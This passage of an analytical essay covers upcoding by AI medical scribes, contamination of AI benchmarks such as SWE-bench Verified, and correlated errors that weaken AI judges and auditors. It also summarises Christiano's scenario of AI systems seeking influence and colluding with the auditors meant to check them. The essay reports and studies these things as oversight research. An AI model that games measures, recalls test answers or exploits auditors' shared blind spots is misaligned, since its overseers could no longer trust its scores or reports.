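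Trilliant proposes that insurers check the scribe's documentation against their own requirements. This would catch codes that the note doesn't support, but it would miss notes that overstate what happened during the visit, which is the error a scribe is most likely to introduce.

### Doctors with a scribe and doctors without

A better design compares adopters with non-adopters over the same weeks. Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*, did this for 1,565 physicians at the University of California San Francisco (UCSF) between January 2023 and April 2025. Of these, 698 took up a scribe and 867 did not. The outcome was relative value units, the measure Medicare uses to price doctors' services. In simplified form, the model is

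*y*ᵢₜ = *a*ᵢ + *w*ₜ + *βs*ᵢₜ

where *y*ᵢₜ is what physician *i* bills in week *t*, *a*ᵢ is that physician's usual level, *w*ₜ is whatever affects everyone that week, and *s*ᵢₜ is 1 if the physician has a scribe and 0 if not. The effect of the scribe is *β*. The full model also adjusts for differences between patients and visits.

Adopters billed 1.81 more units a week than they otherwise would have, worth $3,044 a year at Medicare's 2025 rates. They saw 0.80 more patients a week and billed 0.04 more units per visit. UCSF reports the extra visits as a 2.8 per cent increase, which implies about 29 visits a week. An extra 0.04 units on each of those visits adds roughly 1.1 units a week, so higher billing per visit may explain more than half of the gain. This split is rough because the weekly and per-visit estimates use different samples.

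The two groups had followed similar trends before adoption, which supports the comparison. But the physicians chose whether to use a scribe, all of them worked for one health system, and Holmgren and colleagues could not tell whether the extra units reflected more care, more accurate coding or upcoding. Insurers denied adopters' claims no more often than other physicians', but this is weak reassurance because denials usually depend on whether the documentation supports the code, and the scribe produces that documentation.

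The design needs physicians without a scribe because their billing reveals *w*ₜ. If adopters go from 50 units a week to 53 while non-adopters go from 50 to 51, the scribe's effect is 2 units. If all physicians had adopted in the same week, they would all have gone to 53, and no one could have told how much of the 3-unit rise came from the scribe and how much from, say, a new billing rule. In the equation, *s*ᵢₜ would be 1 for everyone, and the data would show only the sum of *w*ₜ and *β*.

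Staggered adoption delays this problem, since late adopters can serve as the comparison for early ones until they adopt themselves. The estimates from those years remain valid afterwards, but only for the versions of the scribes used then. If a vendor updates its product after the last physician at a health system has adopted it, that system has no physicians without the update to compare against. Customers of other vendors could serve as the comparison for a while, but three products have most of the market, so there are few such comparisons.

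The Stanford study also used visits in which a physician left the scribe off as a control, alongside the visits of physicians who never adopted it. But physicians decide visit by visit whether to use the scribe, and if they switch it on for complicated patients, it will appear to raise the complexity of the bill. Hospitals that have not adopted scribes are an imperfect control too, because they differ from those that have. In the adoption study, the adoption rate after adjustment for other characteristics was 70.2 per cent for non-profit hospitals and 28.8 per cent for for-profit hospitals.

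Other estimates of the revenue gain vary widely. In the study of five health systems, which covered 8,581 clinicians, including 1,809 adopters (Pennic, 2026), scribe use was associated with 0.49 more visits a week. Mass General Brigham estimates that those extra visits bring in $167 a month per adopter, which reflects patient volume rather than coding. The UCSF gain is about $250 a month. *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs* (Bruce, 2026) describes Peterson Health Technology Institute research in which one health system gained $1,004 a month per provider. A single system's result is a poor guide to the average, especially if it was chosen for its large gain.

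Caroline Pearson, who runs the Peterson institute, told Advisory Board (2026) that investors, insurers and providers had all said in private that scribes were clearly increasing coding intensity. The providers' admission carries some weight because they have little reason to make it. But Pearson also told Axios that good data for 2025, when adoption spread fastest, did not yet exist.

### The hospitals' answer

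The American Hospital Association calls the insurers' claims unsubstantiated in its *Fact Sheet* (2026). It says that patients are older and have more chronic disease, that simpler cases have moved to outpatient clinics, leaving sicker patients in hospital, and that coding guidelines have changed. It also says that AI tools make notes more complete and codes more precise, and that clinicians remain legally responsible for both.

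These explanations fit a gradual rise at every hospital, such as the 2-point rise common to both of Wennberg and colleagues' groups, but they don't explain well why a diagnosis tripled at some hospitals and hardly moved at others. Population ageing, for example, wouldn't be limited to certain maternity wards.

The association also argues circularly when it cites one of its main figures, a 5 per cent rise in the case mix index between 2019 and 2024, as evidence that patients are sicker. The index would also rise if only the coding had changed. Evidence on staffing or laboratory results would be more persuasive.

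The association has a stronger case when it accuses insurers of inconsistency. Several of the companies that say hospitals exaggerate illness have also told investors or regulators that their own members are sicker than before, and Medicare pays them more when members' risk scores rise. This is a reason to distrust both sides' accounts of how sick patients are and to prefer measures that neither side's payment depends on.

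### Downcoding, and who pays for it

Insurers are already acting, before better evidence is available. Dai and colleagues report that since October 2025, Cigna has automatically paid many level 4 and 5 visits at one level lower unless the documentation clearly supports the higher level. Aetna Better Health has introduced similar reviews. According to Advisory Board, many insurers now have programmes that identify "outlier" bills at these levels and pay them one level lower.

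The hospital association objects that insurers often cut the payment without looking at the record, and that many reverse the decision when the provider appeals. If so, the policy mostly penalises providers who can't afford to appeal. Programmes that do check the documentation put doctors without a scribe at a disadvantage, because a doctor who did the same work but typed only three lines has less to show than one with a long scribe-written note.

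An insurer can offset a shared increase in billing by lowering its rates for everyone, as Medicare did with hospitals. Dai and colleagues warn that late adopters could then miss the temporary gain and still be paid the lower rates. Suppose an insurer pays $100 for an average visit, a scribe raises that by 4 per cent, and three quarters of practices adopt one. To bring total spending back down, the insurer cuts its rates by about 3 per cent. Practices with a scribe now receive $101 a visit, and those without receive $97.

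The practices without a scribe can get back to $101 by adopting one. Once they do, the insurer has to cut again, and every practice is back at $100, less the cost of the software. Codes are then 4 per cent higher at every practice, and the insurer's correction has left no control group to show what they would have been without scribes. The practices that go longest without a scribe may be the ones least able to absorb the loss. In the adoption study, scribes were less common at hospitals with weak operating margins and at those outside metropolitan areas, and Dai and colleagues expect safety-net clinics, which serve poorer patients, to lag as well.

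### Checking notes against recordings

Dai and colleagues recommend random audits that compare the audio of a visit with the signed note. Such an audit would still work if every doctor used the same scribe, because it checks each note against the visit. It would catch notes that record an examination that never took place or turn a passing remark into a diagnosis. It would not settle whether a diagnosis was medically justified. For anemia, that takes a blood test, and a scribe cannot alter the result.

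Trilliant argues that scribes make fraud easier to investigate because they leave a digital record of every encounter. GAO, however, found few independent studies of the tools' accuracy and notes that some tools may not keep the recordings or transcripts. Storing recorded medical conversations also creates a serious privacy risk, since someone could break into the system that holds them. Keeping audio from only a small random sample of visits would reduce that risk, but neither the doctor nor the vendor should know in advance which visits are in the sample.

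## AI benchmarks: when leading models have all seen the test

Auditors of AI scribes can keep their sample of visits secret, but many tests of AI models use public questions. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, and a model's score is usually the share it gets right. Leaderboards, which rank models by these scores, are peer comparisons. They show which model did better on the same test, but not how well either would have done on questions that were new to it.

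Contamination occurs when test items or their solutions get into a model's training data. Much of that data comes from the web, where people post benchmark questions and answers. A model trained on those pages may recall an answer instead of working it out, which inflates its score even if nobody meant to cheat. The developer may not know this has happened. Developers often delete training text that shares long runs of words with a test, but this can miss paraphrases.

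### New problems to match an old test

In 2024, differences between models still helped researchers see the problem. OpenAI released GSM8k, a collection of about 8,500 school arithmetic problems, in 2021, and by 2024 the best models scored above 95 per cent on it. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) compared models' GSM8k scores with their scores on a new test, GSM1k, to find out how much of their performance came from memory.

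People wrote all the new problems without help from language models. Each writer saw three GSM8k problems and wrote a new one that took a given number of steps to solve. Other workers then solved it without seeing the writer's answer, and the team discarded the problem if the two answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed the quality checks, and the team cut these to 1,205 so that the answers would be about as large as those in GSM8k.

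The method, like a retest in a school, needs the two tests to be equally hard. For model *i*, the fall in its score from the old test to the new one is

old score − new score = *h* + *g*ᵢ

where *h* is how much harder the new test is and *g*ᵢ is how much the old score was inflated. The team had three checks on *h*. When 19 people tried to pick out the one new problem in a set of five, they succeeded 21.8 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing. Another 14 people, working against the clock, solved an average of 4.07 old problems and 4.36 new ones in 15 minutes. And two early models whose training data predated GSM8k did about equally well on both tests, though both were weak, so this check is probably the least informative.

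Scores fell by up to 8 per cent on the new problems. Nearly every version of the Phi and Mistral models did worse, and the Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed the same pattern to a lesser extent. Leading models, including those in the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, showed little or no drop. A harder test should have lowered their scores too, so their steady scores are further evidence that *h* was close to zero. If every model had fallen by 8 per cent, only the checks on people and the two early models would have indicated that the cause was contamination rather than GSM1k being harder.

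A small drop doesn't prove that a model's training data was clean, because a model that can solve a problem anyway gains little from having seen it before. Zhang and colleagues lean towards this explanation for the leading models, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and the company seems unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

Memorisation explained only part of the drops. The team measured the probability each model assigned to the exact text of the GSM8k test, on the assumption that a model assigns higher probability to text it has trained on. Models that assigned the text a higher probability tended to have larger drops, but the correlation was only 0.36. One of the models with the most inflated scores assigned the text a fairly low probability. Its developers had trained it with a second model that graded each step of its reasoning, which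 may have passed on hints about the solutions. Other developers may have trained on very similar problems, or released whichever version of their model scored best on GSM8k. The models with inflated scores could still do arithmetic. Phi-2's score dropped by 6 per cent, for example, but it solved more than half of the new problems.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a real bug report or request, along with the project's code from before the fix, and has to write the change. It never sees the tests that decide whether it passes. OpenAI assembled the set in 2024, after engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks from an earlier version, and developers later quoted their scores on it when they released new models.

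The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose slowly over the six months before February 2026, from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent, and nothing about that rise looked suspicious. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives the reasons for abandoning the benchmark, which came from inspecting the tasks and questioning the models.

The inspection covered 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4 per cent, or about 82 tasks. In 35.5 per cent of the audited tasks, the tests required a detail that the description left open. For example, one set of tests called a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct fix would fail if it used another name. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for features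 that the description didn't cover, such as fixes for two other bugs. The inspection included only tasks that o3 couldn't reliably solve, so the share of faulty tasks among all 500 is probably lower.

Faults of this kind increase the advantage a model gains from contamination, because a model trained on the original repair can reproduce the function name the tests require. OpenAI first noticed the problem in its own GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. One task's tests required a setting called `edit_only` that the task description did not mention, and the model's written reasoning included the detail that Django, the software under repair, had added such a setting around version 4.1. The 31 tasks make up 6.2 per cent of the benchmark. If GPT-5.2 solved all of them from memory, memory added about as much to its score as the best score had risen over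 the previous six months.

OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models: its own GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For each task, GPT-5 had the description, the original repair and the tests, and it could use up to 15 turns to draw out what the other model had memorized. A judge model rated how much task-specific detail each reply added. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away.

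All three models reproduced parts of some tasks. GPT-5.2 gave the exact repair for a login bug after seeing a fragment of its description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a task's description and repair when given little more than its identifier. OpenAI also found that models were more likely to solve tasks they had seen in training. It concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark. It stopped reporting its own scores and asked other developers to do the same. The research organisation Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark independently, labels it "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

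### Present in all, but not shown to be equal

The audit found exposure in every model it probed, but it did not establish that the exposure was equal, because OpenAI did not publish how many tasks each model remembered. Even a count would be hard to interpret, since a model may have learned a text and still not recite it when questioned. OpenAI also chose models that answer without extended reasoning, and acknowledged that they probably differed in capability.

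Outsiders can't settle the matter from the training data either. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, report that most developers don't publish how much their training data overlaps with the tests, and nobody else has the data to calculate it. Even those figures would not be enough, because the same exposure can inflate one score but not another. In the GSM1k study, the Llemma models had trained on a few GSM8k problems but showed almost no inflation. Schaeffer (2026), in *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, says that contamination is more complicated on tests with long written answers than on tests that need only a few characters.

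The order of models on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard may be roughly right, since equal gaming preserves rankings, or one model may rank higher because it remembers more of the test. The evidence that the scores themselves are too high is much stronger. Knowing Django's history is useful for repairing Django, but a company can't conclude from a score of 80.9 per cent that the model would fix four in five bugs in its private code.

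### Practice for the kind of question

A model can also gain an advantage without seeing any test items. If its training includes many multiple-choice questions, it will probably do better on any multiple-choice test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task and say it is "not a malpractice". Developers do it when they mix questions and answers into the text a model first learns from, or when they choose that text by checking which mixture raises benchmark scores. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that does this openly. It ranks documents by how closely they resemble benchmark examples. Even the top-ranked documents were only moderately similar to the examples, so the method falls well short of copying the test.

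Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 models, which they divided into those trained before and after November 2023, around the time when developers began to report such practices. They fitted the equation

*A* = *α* max(0, log *C* − *c*) + *θN* + *r*

Here *A* is a model's accuracy, *C* is the amount of computing used in its main training, *c* is the point at which models start to beat chance, and *r* is the score from pure guessing. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so *θ* is the gap in accuracy between newer and older models that used the same amount of computing.

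Newer models scored about 7 points higher than older ones on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and 19 points higher on GSM8k, a mathematics test. The researchers then gave every model the same extra training before testing again, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests to prepare for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems to prepare for GSM8k. Both gaps shrank to half a point.

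The table includes two more checks for multiple-choice practice, using ARC, which contains school science questions, and HellaSwag, which tests common sense. In both tests, the scoring program normally looks at which of four answers the model rates as the most likely continuation of the question, without showing the model a list of options. The researchers ran both tests this way and then again as ordinary multiple choice.

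| Test and format | Gap between newer and older models, in points | Gap after equal training |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple choice | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| MMLU, likeliest continuation | 0.8 | – |
| GSM8k | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| ARC, likeliest continuation | 0.1 | – |
| ARC, multiple choice | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag, likeliest continuation | 1.2 | – |
| HellaSwag, multiple choice | 11.4 | 0.9 |

None of the gaps below 2 points was statistically significant. The large gaps on ARC and HellaSwag appeared when the format changed but the questions stayed the same. That is hard to explain by memorised answers, and fits the idea that newer models were better at multiple choice without knowing more. On a test meant to measure knowledge, this inflates scores just as schools do by drilling a question format. GSM8k is less clear-cut, since a model that has practised 600,000 mathematics problems may well have become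 better at mathematics.

The researchers also created the gap on purpose by giving copies of the older models the extra training. The copies led the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8k, slightly more than newer models had led older ones. When both groups then received the training, the lead fell to 0.6 points on each test. Practice alone is evidently enough to produce a lead as large as the newer models had, though this doesn't prove that they owed theirs to practice.

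### The same preparation for every model

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues doubt that anyone can detect or forbid this kind of practice, so they recommend giving every model the same practice. They compare it to altitude training for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage, but the organisers did not ban such training. In the study, equal training erased the apparent superiority of the Qwen 1.5 models over two other families, and most of the apparent progress since November 2023 for a given amount of computing.

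In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tried the remedy on 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They trained every model separately for each benchmark, producing 1,464 trained models, and checked whether the benchmarks then ranked the models in the same order. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The average rose from 0.52 to 0.76, which means that two benchmarks agreed on which of two models was better about 88 per cent of the time after the training, up from about 76 per cent. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

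The benchmarks could agree because they now all share the same error. To check, Zhang and colleagues also ranked the models by how well they predicted new text from Wikipedia, a question-and-answer site and scientific papers. All of it was written in 2025, after every model in the study had been released, so none could have seen it. Giving the models equal training for both the benchmarks and the new text raised the average agreement between the two sets of rankings from 0.48 to 0.74, which suggests that the training removed a real distortion.

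The result depends on having suitable training data, which many benchmarks no longer provide. The choice of data matters too. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) gave one small model 1,000 examples from each of four collections in turn, and its accuracy on a mathematics benchmark varied by more than 16 per cent depending on the collection. Their alternative needs only one solved example, which teaches the model the format. The model then practises on the benchmark's own questions without seeing the answers. It tries each question several times, and the training rewards the answer it gives most often.

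Wang and Heckel applied this to a mathematics model and to versions of it that other researchers had trained further to improve its reasoning. Those versions reportedly beat the original by an average of 27 points, but that lead almost disappeared once every model had practised. A version trained on the output of a much stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, kept an advantage, so the method doesn't erase all differences between models.

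To check whether models that practise on test questions learn only those questions, Wang and Heckel let models practise on half of the questions and tested them on the other half. The scores were nearly the same, which is good evidence that the models did not merely learn the practice questions. The experiment can't rule out earlier contamination, because a model that had already memorised answers to both halves would do equally well on each.

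### Why equal preparation doesn't correct the level

Suppose two models can each solve half of the problems a user will bring them. One has never practised for the benchmark and scores 40 per cent, and the other has practised a lot and scores 60. After equal training, both score 65. This removes the false lead, which helps a user choose between them, but 65 is further than either original score from the 50 per cent they can actually solve. In the arithmetic of common gaming, the training replaces the unequal amounts *g*ᵢ with a similar amount for every model, which remains in the score.

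For some purposes the higher score is the right one. On a test of diagnosis from hospital records, Wang and Heckel found that models scored poorly at first, partly because they didn't know what the task required, but after practice were about as accurate as human doctors. The later score is useful to a hospital that plans to train a model for the job, and the earlier score to one that plans to use the model as it comes. Zhang and colleagues also distinguish a model's potential from its performance as released, and recommend measuring both. Neither score measures how the model would do on cases unlike those in the benchmark.

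Equal preparation also doesn't fully correct for the worst contamination, because practice with similar problems won't give one model the particular answers that another has memorised. Outsiders can rarely apply the method to the leading commercial models, because some companies don't easily allow others to train them. The largest model in the train-before-test study had 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), a limit chosen to keep computing costs down. The study therefore doesn't show whether the ranking of the models that OpenAI probed would stay the same after equal preparation.

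The level matters most when someone has to decide whether a model is capable enough to need restrictions. OpenAI's framework for preparing for dangerous capabilities includes tracking progress in autonomous programming, and a correct ranking is of little use for that.

### How long a fresh test stays fresh

OpenAI initially recommended switching to a new test, SWE-bench Pro. When it checked whether models remembered the tasks, it found fewer and milder cases, and no model could reproduce a complete repair. But within eight months, the best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that a second audit then found that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation.

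Some of the rise is probably real progress, and the audit examined faulty tasks, not memory, but its figures allow a check that doesn't rely on comparing models. AI agents supervised by humans judged 27.4 per cent of the tasks broken, and human engineers judged 34.1 per cent broken. Some of these had tests so lax that an incomplete repair could pass. Excluding them leaves 23 to 25 per cent of all tasks with faults that should have made them harder. A model that passed every other task and none of these would score between 75 and 77 per cent, so the model that scored 80.3 must have passed at least about 25 of those faulty tasks. It might have guessed what the tests wanted, worked it out from the surrounding code or remembered the original repair. The calculation can't show which, and some broken tasks may still be solvable.

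Freshness is also a matter of degree, because a new test may closely resemble material that models have already seen. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) study "soft contamination", which includes training items that mean the same as a test item but use different words. Some developers now look for such items. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes checking 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks for identical passages, near-duplicates and similar meaning. This is more thorough than matching strings of words, but it covers only those training tasks, not what the underlying model learned earlier.

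Keeping a test private prevents most accidental contamination, since its questions never reach the web. OpenAI recommends more benchmarks of this kind, with tasks written by specialists and graded by trained reviewers, though it concedes that they take a lot of resources. They also require trust, because outside engineers can't read the tasks to look for faulty tests. Reviewers found the faults in both versions of SWE-bench only because they could read the tasks.

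A private test also doesn't stay entirely private once someone uses it. To test commercial models on GSM1k, Zhang and colleagues had to send the problems to the companies running them. They believed that companies don't usually train on such material, but they held back a few finished problems as a precaution. If a later model did much better on the problems companies had received than on the reserved ones, that would suggest the former had leaked into its training data. Testing a commercial model on the reserved problems means sending those out too, so each can serve as an untouched comparison only once.

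## How alike the errors and outputs of AI models are

Hospitals that buy AI scribes and insurers that check their bills may end up relying on language models from the same few companies. The same could happen wherever organisations delegate work that is measured to AI, such as marking coursework or writing safety reports. If a model tends to produce work that scores well without being better, every organisation that uses it could game its measure in the same direction, without agreeing to and perhaps without knowing it. Peer comparison would then miss the gaming that the users had in common.

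A model can stop peer comparison from exposing manipulated results only if it raises the measured results by similar amounts at different organisations. Most of the research addresses a related but separate question, how often different models make the same mistakes.

### Measured goals and automated auditors

Paul Christiano's influential essay *What failure looks like* (2019) argues that machine learning will widen the gap between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not, because trial and error works only when someone can quickly measure the result. One example is the difference between reducing reported crime and preventing crime. Christiano expects people to close such gaps for a while by improving the measures, until this becomes too complex for human reasoning.

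The second half of the essay concerns AI systems that try to expand their own influence. Christiano argues that people can suppress this behaviour only while they understand more than the systems do, and that automated safeguards would come under the same pressure as the systems they monitor. In a story published two years later, he imagines a factory that colludes with the auditors who value its output. People respond by penalising reports that later prove false, adding sensors, and auditing the auditors. Eventually the only way to tell whether a factory is making widgets or weapons is to ask another AI system.

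Both are scenarios, not evidence, and neither covers peer comparison or organisations that share a model. They raise the question of whether an AI auditor would notice another AI system's errors, which depends partly on how similar the two systems' errors are.

### Algorithmic monoculture

Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The name comes from farming, where planting a single crop variety exposes every field to the same disease. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that algorithmic monoculture can do harm even without a shock that hits everyone at once. The group's decisions can get worse when everyone adopts the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than the alternative for each decision-maker alone.

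A voting example, simpler than their model, shows how. Suppose three doctors read a scan and the majority decides. If each doctor is right 85 per cent of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 94 per cent of the time. Now suppose all three follow the same software, which is right 90 per cent of the time. Each doctor's accuracy rises by 5 percentage points, but the majority's accuracy falls to 90 per cent because all three now make the same mistakes.

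Raghavan has since taken a milder view. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) conclude in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that monoculture is "less problematic than its critics have supposed". They doubt, for example, that it makes people more likely to be rejected everywhere at once. But this debate is mostly about fairness to the people the algorithm judges. A monoculture could treat all of them fairly and still leave an investigator with no independent decisions to compare.

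### The same wrong answers

Using different models provides less protection if the models make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues studied this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), using two public leaderboards that record each model's answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. For every pair of models, they took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer. They left out the other questions because any two good models agree on most of those.

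| Leaderboard | Models | Agreement if wrong answers were random | Actual agreement | Excess as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 33 per cent | 60 per cent | 40 per cent |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 13 | 42 | 34 |

The widely quoted 60 per cent comes from Helm, a Stanford leaderboard whose questions have four options. Two models that choose at random among the three wrong options will agree a third of the time, so agreement exceeds chance by 27 points. Most questions on the Hugging Face leaderboard have ten options, which makes chance agreement much rarer. The last column divides the excess by the largest excess possible. On that scale the two leaderboards are closer than their raw rates of 60 and 42 per cent.

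Even a third may be too low a baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Suppose that on each question, 75 per cent of the models that answer wrongly choose the same option, while 15 and 10 per cent choose the other two wrong options. Two models with nothing else in common would then give the same answer on 0.75² + 0.15² + 0.10², or 59.5 per cent, of the questions they both get wrong. The way people wrote the questions could therefore account for the whole figure. The cause makes no immediate difference to someone who uses one model to check another, since both still give the same wrong answer. It matters for the remedy, because a more varied set of models would help only if some of them avoided the popular wrong option.

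More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies. On Helm, Kim and colleagues' regression implies that two models of average accuracy from different companies agree 60 per cent of the time, and about 74 per cent if both are one standard deviation more accurate. A shared company adds only 2 points. On Hugging Face, high accuracy in both models adds 5 points, a shared company 7 and a shared underlying design 8. Faulty answer keys may explain some of the accuracy effect. If the official answer is wrong, better models will tend to agree on the right one, and the leaderboard will count this as a shared mistake.

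Shared mistakes greatly reduce the value of asking several models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent. If 15 models were each right 80 per cent of the time and their mistakes were independent, a majority vote would be right more than 99 per cent of the time.

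Some mistakes are less widely shared. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. If the models had chosen at random, about 23 per cent of them would have picked the most popular wrong answer. The actual share varied by question and was spread fairly evenly between 23 and 100 per cent, so the models all gave the same wrong answer to some questions, while their answers to others looked close to random.

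### AI judges and models like them

Companies and researchers increasingly use one model to mark another's work. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether such judges favour models that resemble them. They first needed a measure of resemblance that high accuracy would not inflate:

*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

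Chance agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would give the same answer. If two models are each right 80 per cent of the time on four-option questions, chance agreement is 0.8² + 0.2²/3, or about 65 per cent. If they actually agree 75 per cent of the time, *κ* is about 0.28. A value of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. The full version of *κ* uses the probability that each model assigns to every option, so that a near-tie doesn't count as a firm choice.

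Nine models then marked other models' written answers to 8,707 questions as right or wrong, without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them. Some of the higher marks were deserved, because accurate judges tend to resemble accurate models, but similarity and marks still had a correlation of between 0.35 and 0.65 after Goel and colleagues allowed for accuracy. For example, the judge Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71 per cent of the answers from a small model in its own family and 67 per cent of those from the larger Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small model had been right 41 per cent of the time and the Llama model 51 per cent.

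Kim and colleagues also found that judges overrated models weaker than themselves, because a judge accepts a wrong answer when it would have given the same one. Gradient Institute (2026) warns that agreement among several AI checkers, which a supervisor would normally take as a sign of reliability, may come from a shared weakness. In a random audit, similarity between the auditor's model and the audited one lowers *d*, the chance that the auditor recognises gaming when it is present.

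Goel and colleagues also sorted 130 models into five bands of accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same band. Similarity rose with accuracy, as Kim and colleagues also found. Both studies relied mainly on multiple-choice questions. Goel and colleagues also say they have not shown that similarity causes the judges' generosity. Testing that would require making a model less similar without making it worse, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably.

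### Shared mistakes or hard questions

Two models can seem alike simply because some questions are easy and others hard. Suppose two models each get 95 per cent of the easy half of a test right and 25 per cent of the hard half. Each is right on 60 per cent of the whole test, so a baseline calculated from accuracy alone would have them both right or both wrong on 52 per cent of the questions. But even if their answers to any given question were independent, the true figure would be 76.5 per cent.

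Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, added difficulty to the baseline. They used a standard model from educational testing, in which the probability that model *j* answers item *i* correctly is

Φ(*a*ᵢ*θ*ⱼ + *e*ᵢ)

Here *θ*ⱼ is the model's ability, *e*ᵢ is how easy the item is, and *a*ᵢ is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. The function Φ turns the sum into a probability. Jo and colleagues treated every answer option as a separate item, so the baseline also accounts for tempting wrong answers.

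On Helm, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs it turned slightly negative. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, some excess agreement remained, and the models that grouped together tended to share a developer or model family rather than a strength in a particular subject. Jo and colleagues conclude that there is some monoculture among the Hugging Face models but don't decide whether there is any among the Helm models.

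They leave it undecided because they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model has the same blind spot, the questions in it simply look hard. Jo and colleagues showed this by analysing OpenAI's models alone. The models seemed almost unrelated, and their similarity appeared only as the researchers added other companies' models. The same happened with 40 classifiers of a single type that predicted people's incomes.

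The same problem arises when everyone games alike. If all the models share an error, the analysis treats it as question difficulty, which is part of the baseline, and detects only departures from that baseline. Jo and colleagues prove more generally that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement. An outside estimate of difficulty would help, for instance from people who take the same test. If most people answer a question easily and every model gets it wrong, difficulty is a poor explanation, although the result would depend on which people took the test.

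The study weakens the evidence that models are alike in general, but it doesn't clearly overturn the finding that better models are more alike. Goel and colleagues tested whether question difficulty explained that trend and found only slightly more similarity on harder questions. Difficulty could still explain much of the similarity between models at every level of accuracy.

### One model in different hands

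Gorecki and Hardt (2025), in *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, provide the broadest counterevidence. They gave 50 language models six prediction tasks, with four versions of the prompt, the written instructions given to a model. The models were similar, but very few people got an unfavourable prediction from all of them. Changing the prompt also changed some of a single model's predictions, so two organisations that buy the same model may decide differently about the same person.

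Kim and colleagues' hiring simulation is less reassuring. Up to 20 simulated firms ranked the same applicants for a job, and each interviewed its top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20 per cent got none. Considerably more applicants got no interview when every firm used the same model than when the firms used different ones. The simulation may exaggerate how often real applicants would be shut out, because all the firms had the same job description and some of the excluded applicants may have suited no firm.

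Equally accurate models can also disagree about individual cases, which researchers call model multiplicity. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), standard training often fails to produce this diversity unless developers aim for it. Organisations can also make their models differ by fine-tuning them, which means training them further on chosen examples. Wang and Heckel's benchmark experiments showed that the choice of examples can change a model's accuracy considerably.

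Written work may be harder to diversify than predictions. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (2024) found that models' text and code varied less than the material they had learned from. As Kim and colleagues describe the research, neither new prompts nor a setting that makes outputs more random solved the problem. A small change in wording can flip a close yes-or-no prediction, but it probably wouldn't stop a model from habitually writing long, complete-looking notes. Such habits matter more for gaming because they affect nearly every document in the same direction.

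### Forecasts that were all too high

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all older models by now, for the probabilities of 568 events from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so the errors have a direction as well as a size. The errors of any two models had an average correlation of 0.77. Leaving out questions whose outcomes the models had probably learned in training made almost no difference.

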